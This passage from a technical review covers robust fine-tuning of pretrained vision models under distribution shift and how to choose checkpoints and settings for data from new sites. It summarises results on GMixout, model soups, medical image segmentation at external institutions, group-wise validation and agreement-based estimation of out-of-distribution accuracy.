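GMixout and LoRA had almost the same ID accuracy in both cases, so GMixout's higher OOD accuracy does not come from learning the task less thoroughly. But simple interpolation had about the same OOD accuracy as GMixout and higher ID accuracy. GMixout's advantage is clearer on iWildCam, where it scored 51.8 ID and 38.4 OOD, compared with 46.5 and 36.4 for full fine-tuning.

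Comparing the soup with the interpolated model gives more evidence about the cause. Averaging runs cancels the changes that differ between them and keeps those they share, while interpolation shrinks both kinds. On sketches, the soup raised OOD accuracy by 3.5 points and interpolation by 12.8, so most of the harm seems to come from changes that every run makes, not from an unlucky seed. On ImageNet, changes that differ between runs seem to account for more of the harm, because a soup raised average OOD accuracy from 56.5% to 60.0%, slightly above the zero-shot model's 59.1%.

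To test which part of GMixout mattered, the researchers kept the moving reference values but trained all the weights at once. After training on sketches, this version had 68.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the full method. Training random subsets of the weights therefore contributed much of the gain. This may make the averaged models more varied, as the researchers argue, or limit how far the weights move.

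They also extended training on ImageNet from 10 to 30 epochs.

| Method | ID, 10 epochs | ID, 30 epochs | OOD, 10 epochs | OOD, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMixout | 82.8% | 83.1% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| LoRA | 83.7% | 83.5% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Training one fixed random subset of weights | 83.2% | 83.2% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| Mixout | 82.7% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 50.8% |

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues describe GMixout as the most resilient method. It kept the highest OOD accuracy but had a small trade-off: ID accuracy rose by 0.3 points and OOD accuracy fell by 0.6. LoRA's average OOD accuracy did not fall. The test did not include full fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the usual decline GMixout prevents.

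### Preserving outputs instead of weights

A fine-tuned model can stay close to its original weights and still behave very differently on some images. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore tried to preserve the model's outputs. They had no OOD images to train on, so they made substitutes by randomly altering the training images. If x is a training image, x̃ its altered copy, f₀ the pretrained model and f the model in training, the loss is

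L = L_classification + λ₁ · mean |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · mean KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

The λ₁ term keeps the model's predictions on altered images close to those of the pretrained model. The λ₂ term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions for an image and for its altered copy.

Each term improved on ordinary fine-tuning, the λ₁ term helped more under shift, and combining the terms worked best. On four CLIP networks, Yuan and colleagues report higher ID accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning and higher OOD accuracy than the pretrained model. Penalties on changes to weights, features or class scores worked well on only some networks.

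These results are compatible with Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, in which replay failed. Replay preserves the model's behaviour on images from the old task, while the λ₁ term preserves it on altered images from the new task, which are closer to the OOD test images.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the pretrained weights by equal amounts in random directions. They chose some directions to limit changes in the model's outputs and others to limit changes in its weights, features or class scores. Limiting changes in the outputs preserved OOD accuracy most consistently. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because a weight change chosen to have little effect on a model's outputs will naturally preserve most of its accuracy.

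The benefit may also come from the altered images. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that altering images in the same way during ordinary full fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy on DomainNet by 1.2 points after training on photographs and 0.6 after training on sketches. Those gains are small, but a fair comparison would use the same altered images with the competing penalties.

### Separating the head, distance and averaging

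There is good evidence that starting fine-tuning from a random head reduces robustness when the pretrained features suit the shifted data. The CLIP results show that a random head cannot be the only cause of the loss, and that training the head alone can lower OOD accuracy.

Distance from the pretrained model is harder to test as a cause, because most of the remedies reduce it. Interpolating halfway back to the pretrained weights halves the change in the weights. A soup also reduces the distance. If five runs moved the weights equally far in unrelated directions, their average would lie only 45% as far from the starting point as each run does. Starting with a probed head reduces the movement of the features, and GMixout repeatedly pulls the weights back towards earlier values. Any of these methods could work by limiting movement, even if it was designed for another reason.

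Comparing Zhu and colleagues' two kinds of mixture helps to distinguish the benefit of combining models from the effect of staying close to the zero-shot weights. Mixing outputs does not change the fine-tuned weights, yet it raised OOD accuracy from 53.7% to as much as 61.8%. Mixing weights raised it to 63.5%. Most of the gain was therefore possible without moving the fine-tuned weights back toward the zero-shot ones. At similar ID accuracy, mixing weights still gave OOD accuracy about two points higher than mixing outputs, for reasons that are unclear.

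A cleaner test would compare a soup with a single run interpolated back to the same distance from the pretrained weights, using the α that gave equal ID accuracy. Varying the learning rate separately would show how much of each remedy's benefit comes from smaller steps. The tests also need tasks that the pretrained model does not do well. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on drawings and paintings is high, so fine-tuning can lower it a lot, and interpolating back towards the pretrained weights helps. On iWildCam, full fine-tuning nearly tripled the smaller CLIP model's OOD score, and interpolating halfway back lost part of that gain.

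## Choosing a checkpoint or setting for data from new sites

Someone who deploys a model has to choose one checkpoint and one group of settings, usually using labels from the training source alone. When in-distribution and OOD accuracy decouple, they give up the difference in OOD accuracy between the model they choose and the best one they could have chosen.

A simple formula shows when this cost is large. Suppose the candidates' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of σ, and the score used to choose among them has a correlation of ρ with OOD accuracy. If both are normally distributed, the chosen candidate will beat the average one by about

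gain = c ρ σ,

where c depends on the number of candidates and is 1.54 for ten. A perfect score would gain cσ, so the expected cost of an imperfect one is cσ(1 − ρ).

For the ten Camelyon17 runs that differed only in seed, the standard deviation of OOD accuracy (σ) was 4.9 points. If validation accuracy was unrelated to OOD accuracy among them, the run with the highest validation accuracy would on average have an OOD accuracy about 7.5 points lower than the best run's. This loss nearly disappears along a well-fitted line, where the correlation between the two accuracies (ρ) is close to 1. In a perfect trade-off, ρ is −1 and the chosen model is as far below average as the best one is above it. When σ is small, the loss is small even if validation accuracy is unrelated to OOD accuracy.

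### Segmentation models at other institutions

In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li (2026) measured how useful ID scores are for such choices when the new data come from other institutions. Their models outlined polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound scans, and skin lesions in magnified photographs. They fine-tuned DINOv2-Small, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. They also trained two convolutional segmentation networks from scratch: a plain U-Net and a residual U-Net, which adds shortcut connections around groups of layers.

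The main score was the Dice coefficient. If P is the set of pixels the model marks as lesion and T is the set an expert marked, then

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|),

which is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for no overlap. Kutlusan and Li chose every checkpoint, learning rate and configuration by Dice on ID validation images. They then tested the chosen models on eight external datasets. The table gives average Dice, with DINOv2 fine-tuned by LoRA.

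| Task | Plain U-Net, ID then external | Residual U-Net, ID then external | DINOv2, ID then external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.880, 0.737 | 0.872, 0.712 | 0.878, 0.778 |
| Breast lesions | 0.818, 0.643 | 0.824, 0.622 | 0.803, 0.709 |
| Skin lesions | not reported, 0.888 | not reported, 0.882 | not reported, 0.907 |

DINOv2 had the highest Dice on all eight external datasets, but it had no clear advantage in distribution. On breast scans, choosing by in-distribution Dice would have meant using the residual U-Net, which scored 0.087 lower than DINOv2 on external data. Its in-distribution lead was only 0.021, on 54 validation images that Kutlusan and Li had also used to decide when to stop training. With a quarter of the breast training data, the residual U-Net was 0.004 behind DINOv2 on validation images and 0.104 behind on external data.

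This large failure of ID validation concerns a choice between a pretrained network and networks trained from scratch. The gap was smaller between different ways of fine-tuning DINOv2. LoRA's rank setting determines how many weights it trains. On breast scans, raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased validation Dice from 0.757 to 0.803 but slightly lowered Dice on both external datasets. BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (constants added inside each layer), scored 0.785 on validation images, below rank-32 LoRA, but beat it by 0.020 on one external dataset and 0.040 on the other. Part of this lead may come from Kutlusan and Li searching for BitFit's learning rate in each domain while using a fixed one for LoRA.

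Average Dice also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes, much as overall accuracy can hide groups of examples that follow a different trend. On CVC-ColonDB, an external set of 380 polyp images, rank-32 LoRA marked no polyp in ten images. The other DINOv2 configurations missed between 25 and 40 polyps completely, while the plain U-Net missed none. The polyps missed by at least one configuration were mostly tiny, with a median area below 1% of the image. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid overlooking polyps might reasonably prefer the U-Net despite its lower Dice.

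### Six searches for the best setting

Kutlusan and Li looked back at six searches over learning rate or LoRA rank and asked whether the setting with the best validation score also scored best on external data.

| Search | Validation choice | External datasets where another setting did better |
|---|---|---|
| BitFit learning rate, polyps | 0.001 | CVC-ColonDB |
| Plain U-Net learning rate, polyps | 0.001 | CVC-ColonDB and CVC-T |
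| Residual U-Net learning rate, polyps | 0.003 | ETIS |
| BitFit learning rate, skin | 0.001 | PH2 |
| LoRA rank, breast | Highest rank | External Dice did not rise steadily with rank |
| BitFit learning rate, breast | 0.003 | None |

In five of the six searches, another setting did better than the one selected by ID validation on at least one external dataset. This is only limited evidence against ID validation, because the test requires the selected setting to come first on every external dataset. If four settings were equally good and their order on each dataset were random, the selected setting would come first on two independent external datasets only one time in 16.

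The differences were also small. When Kutlusan and Li repeated one BitFit run with the same seed, its external Dice changed by up to 0.013 because parts of the computation were not deterministic. They therefore treat differences below 0.013 between two single runs as noise. One repeated run gives only a rough estimate of the noise, and runs with different seeds could differ more. The full results for BitFit on polyps show that choosing on validation data lost little.

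| Learning rate | Validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | External average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |

The rate chosen on validation data, 0.001, also had the best external average, 0.757 against 0.744 for the next rate. Validation scores ranked all four rates in the same order as the external averages. The rate of 0.003 did better than 0.001 on CVC-ColonDB by 0.009, but that difference is below the noise level. The lead of 0.001 in the external average is also just below the noise level. In the skin search, the setting chosen on validation data scored 0.002 lower on average than the best setting. Kutlusan and Li conclude that the best setting on validation data is not the best at every site,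 but that their searches do not show a measurable penalty for choosing it.

Comparisons between methods were less stable. On one skin dataset, averaged over three seeds, full fine-tuning beat rank-8 LoRA by 0.004 (p = 0.001), but rank-32 LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.003 (p = 0.002). The tests measured how consistent the difference was across images, not across training runs, so a low p-value didn't show that the result would hold at another rank. Results also changed with the number of epochs. On one breast dataset, rank 16 led rank 4 by 0.030 after 20 epochs and by 0.001 after 40, while its lead on validation images hardly changed. A developer could easily mistake slower training at low rank for a need for higher rank.

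### Checkpoints of a language model

Choosing a checkpoint within one run is difficult even without a distribution shift. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics problems, in 19 configurations. Each run had between 10 and 31 saved checkpoints. They compared three ways of choosing one:

- Generated accuracy: have each checkpoint answer the validation questions and keep the one with the most correct answers.
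- Checkpoint agreement: find the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that gives it most often. This needs no labels.
- Validation loss: keep the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers.

Papers often report that a selection rule "works" without saying what it improves on. Chang and colleagues separated three possible gains. Let A(r, n) be the test accuracy of the checkpoint that rule r chooses from n validation examples, and let N be the full validation set. The gains are

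gain from more data = A(r, N) − A(r, 32)

gain over validation loss = A(r, N) − A(loss, N)

gain over the final checkpoint = A(r, N) − A(final).

The table gives these gains in percentage points. In the mathematics runs, N was about 310 examples. The commonsense results come from a later replication with 12 new runs and 1,024 validation questions.

| Gain | Generated accuracy, mathematics | Agreement, mathematics | Generated accuracy, commonsense | Agreement, commonsense |
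|---|---|---|---|---|
| From more data | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Over validation loss | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Over the final checkpoint | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for the first two gains but not for the third. Selecting by validation loss did worse than using the final checkpoint, by 0.70 points in mathematics and 0.96 in commonsense. A rule can therefore beat validation loss by nearly a point without finding a checkpoint better than the last one. The confidence intervals for mathematics also rule out average gains over the final checkpoint above about 0.4 points. Individual configurations varied, with selection by generated accuracy beating the final checkpoint in nine of the 19 and doing worse in ten.

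Sampling noise explains part of the difficulty. If one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, the difference in their accuracy measured on 305 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 4,000 questions.

These results do not show that the final checkpoint is a safe choice for a new site, because the test questions were similar in kind to the training questions. In some of the language-model runs described earlier, OOD accuracy peaked early and then fell while ID accuracy kept rising. In such a run, both the final checkpoint and the one with the highest ID accuracy could be poor choices.

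### Validation scores for small groups

A developer who suspects a spurious feature can measure validation accuracy for each group of images instead of overall. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this can fail when some groups are tiny. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on data with a strong spurious feature, then applied several methods to make the networks rely on it less.

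One dataset contained Camelyon17 patches from two hospitals, arranged so that the hospital matched the diagnosis in 98% of the images. The original network was 99.0% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% accurate, barely better than guessing, on a test set in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Overall validation accuracy was clearly the wrong score for choosing a checkpoint or setting for data from new sites.

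For most of the correction methods, Delzer and Bender therefore chose settings by average group accuracy. They divided the images into four groups by class and spurious feature, and weighted each group's accuracy equally. But most of their validation sets had only 200 images, with two in each of the rare groups, so one of those images could change the average by 12.5 points. A model that is right on half of a rare group will get both validation images right one time in four, so a search over many settings is bound to find some that look excellent by luck.

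The effect appeared when Delzer and Bender tested a method that removes the direction associated with the spurious feature from a network's internal features at one layer. On a task of recognizing blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature, validation scores were highest when they applied the method at layer 1, but test scores were highest at layer 6. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the version they selected had 76.6% average group accuracy on the test set, while a version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have reached 81.1%. The follicle dataset had more than two validation images in its rare groups, so having few validation images can lead to a poor choice in less extreme cases too.

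On simple synthetic images of squares, the same procedure chose the best layer. Two examples may be enough to represent a group whose members look almost alike, but too few to represent people who share only a gender and hair colour. The study was also designed as a severe test. It shows that scoring by group is unreliable with a handful of examples, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

### Which data to select on

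We can select a checkpoint or setting using ID validation data, labelled data from another held-out site, or labelled data from the target site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set out the same three options for the DomainBed benchmarks. Each later option is easier to justify but requires data that are harder to get.

ID validation data cost the least and are often plentiful, but they cannot separate models in a vertical spread.

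Data from a held-out site can reveal models that depend on quirks of the training source, but that site has quirks of its own. In the polyp table, selecting BitFit's learning rate on CVC-ColonDB would have given 0.003, because of a difference that could easily be noise. That rate was the worst of the four on ETIS, where it scored 0.569. ID validation selected 0.001, which was also the best rate on ETIS, at 0.687. These are single runs, and one of them may have gone badly by chance, but they show that selecting on external data is not always better than selecting on ID validation. Using several held-out sites and choosing a setting that does reasonably well on all of them reduces the risk of picking one that suits only a single site.

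Boglioni and colleagues' results with language models support the same conclusion, since a checkpoint that did unusually well on one OOD test set did not reliably do well on the others. Holding out a site also leaves less data for training.

Labelled data from the target site measure the right thing, so only sampling noise stands between the score and the answer. If noise adds a standard deviation of s to the measured differences between candidates, the correlation in the earlier formula becomes

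ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²).

Suppose there are ten candidates and s = 3 points. If their true OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, as on Camelyon17, selection gains about 6.4 of the 7.5 points available. If the standard deviation is half a point, it gains about 0.1 points. A few hundred target labels therefore help a lot when seeds or settings produce widely different models, but hardly at all when the candidates are nearly equal.

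### Keeping selection apart from the final test

Once a site has helped to choose a model, its score for that model is too high, because the model was chosen partly for its luck on that site's examples. In the example with s = 3 points, the chosen candidate would appear to beat the average by c√(σ² + s²). This overstates the real gain by more when the real gain is small, by 4.6 points when it is 0.1 (an apparent gain of 4.7) and by 2.4 points when it is 6.4 (an apparent gain of 8.8).

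Chang and colleagues split each test set in half at random, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. On average over 75 runs, the selected checkpoint was 1.33 points more accurate than the final one on the half used for selection and 0.05 points more accurate on the other half.

More examples from the same site would remove this kind of luck, but even an exact measurement there overstates how well the chosen model will do elsewhere, because the model suits that site's equipment, patients and labelling habits. An estimate for new sites has to come from a site that had no influence on the choice.

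A sound design divides the data into three parts:

1. Source data, for training and ordinary validation. Images of one patient, or patches from one slide, must stay on the same side of the split.
2. One or more selection sites, for choosing the method, settings, seed and checkpoint.
3. One or more test sites, which nobody uses until those choices are fixed. The developer tests the chosen model there once and reports each site separately.

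With Camelyon17's five hospitals, for example, a developer could train on data from three, select a checkpoint or setting on the fourth and run the final test on the fifth. A single test hospital gives a weak estimate of accuracy at hospitals in general. To test on more hospitals, the developer can repeat the whole procedure with a different test hospital each time, making every choice again without that hospital's data. If the model is meant for one known hospital, the developer can instead split that hospital's patients between selection and testing, but the result then applies only to that hospital.

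If there is no labelled data for a selection site, the developer can select on source validation data and keep the external sites only for testing, as Kutlusan and Li did. If the developer then tries a second model because of a disappointing test result, the test site becomes a selection site and the developer needs a new test site.

The images used for selection must also not overlap with those used for testing. Kutlusan and Li found that all 60 images in CVC-T, a standard external test set, also appear in CVC-ColonDB. A developer who selected on one and tested on the other would have tested on images already used for selection. Comparing the files byte by byte did not reveal the overlap, because the copies had identical pixels but were encoded differently. Kutlusan and Li also compared images by visual similarity in the breast dataset used for training, and removed 114 of the 647 as near-duplicates.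 In the groups of near-duplicates they inspected, experts had outlined the same scan differently each time.

### Agreement as a check without labels

Unlabelled images from a new site are much easier to get than labelled ones, but how different they look from the training images is a poor guide to accuracy. Kutlusan and Li measured the distance between training and test images in DINOv2's feature space and found that the polyp set farthest from the training data, CVC-T, was also the easiest.

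Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed using the models' predictions instead in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class, correct or not. A developer computes agreement for many pairs of models on both ID validation inputs and unlabelled OOD inputs, then plots each pair's OOD agreement against its ID agreement, with both axes on the probit scale.

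Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy followed a tight line, agreement followed one with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy did not follow a line, neither did agreement. The table gives some of their fits and the average error of their best method for predicting OOD accuracy.

| OOD data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
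| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 1.1 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 2.1 points |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 1.3 points |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 5.0 points |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 5.5 points |

If a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line, the simpler version of the method estimates

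probit(acc_out) = a · probit(acc_in) + b.

On FMoW, the slope a was 0.954 and the intercept b was −0.121. A model with 60% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.253, which gives an estimated OOD probit value of 0.121, or 54.8% accuracy. The line fitted to labelled data gives 53.1%.

This version can estimate how much accuracy a model will lose, but it can't change which model a developer picks. The estimate rises with ID accuracy, so the model with the best validation score always has the best estimate. The more elaborate version also uses how much each model agrees with the others on the new data. For every pair h and h′ it sets

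½[probit(acc_out(h)) + probit(acc_out(h′))] = probit(agr_out) + a · {½[probit(acc_in(h)) + probit(acc_in(h′))] − probit(agr_in)},

where agr_in and agr_out are the pair's ID and OOD agreement. With at least three models, there are enough equations to solve for each model's OOD accuracy. A model that agrees unusually little with the others under shift receives a lower estimate, even if its ID accuracy is high.

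The method is much less accurate on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where developers most need such estimates. On Camelyon17, its average error is larger than the standard deviation between seeds, so it would be a poor way to choose among runs with different seeds. On iWildCam, averaging each model's confidence in its predictions gave a smaller error, 4.5 points. But the weak agreement line is a useful warning that validation accuracy may not rank the candidates correctly, and developers can get this warning before anyone labels a new image.

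A tight agreement line is less conclusive, because the link between agreement and accuracy has been observed but not proved. Candidates that all rely on the same spurious feature will make the same mistakes under shift and still agree. Liang and colleagues saw a milder form of this, in which agreement-based estimates were too high when spurious correlations were present.

Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model, a large pretrained model meant for many tasks, are especially prone to this problem because they share pretrained weights, and brief fine-tuning may leave them with many of the same mistakes. Baek and colleagues tested similarly close models, checkpoints from a single run, and found average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But those networks started from random weights, and errors of that size are too large for choosing among neighbouring checkpoints. Before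 relying on agreement among fine-tuned copies, a developer should check it against labelled data from at least one other site.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of predicting OOD performance without labels, using 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. Besides agreement, the methods include ones that use a model's confidence or check whether its prediction stays the same after a slight change to the image. Many of the models were fine-tuned from pretrained weights, including CLIP's, so the results are relevant to fine-tuning as well as training from scratch.

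Yu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores ranked models or datasets by true performance. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. Good results on corrupted images are therefore little reason to trust a method at a new hospital.
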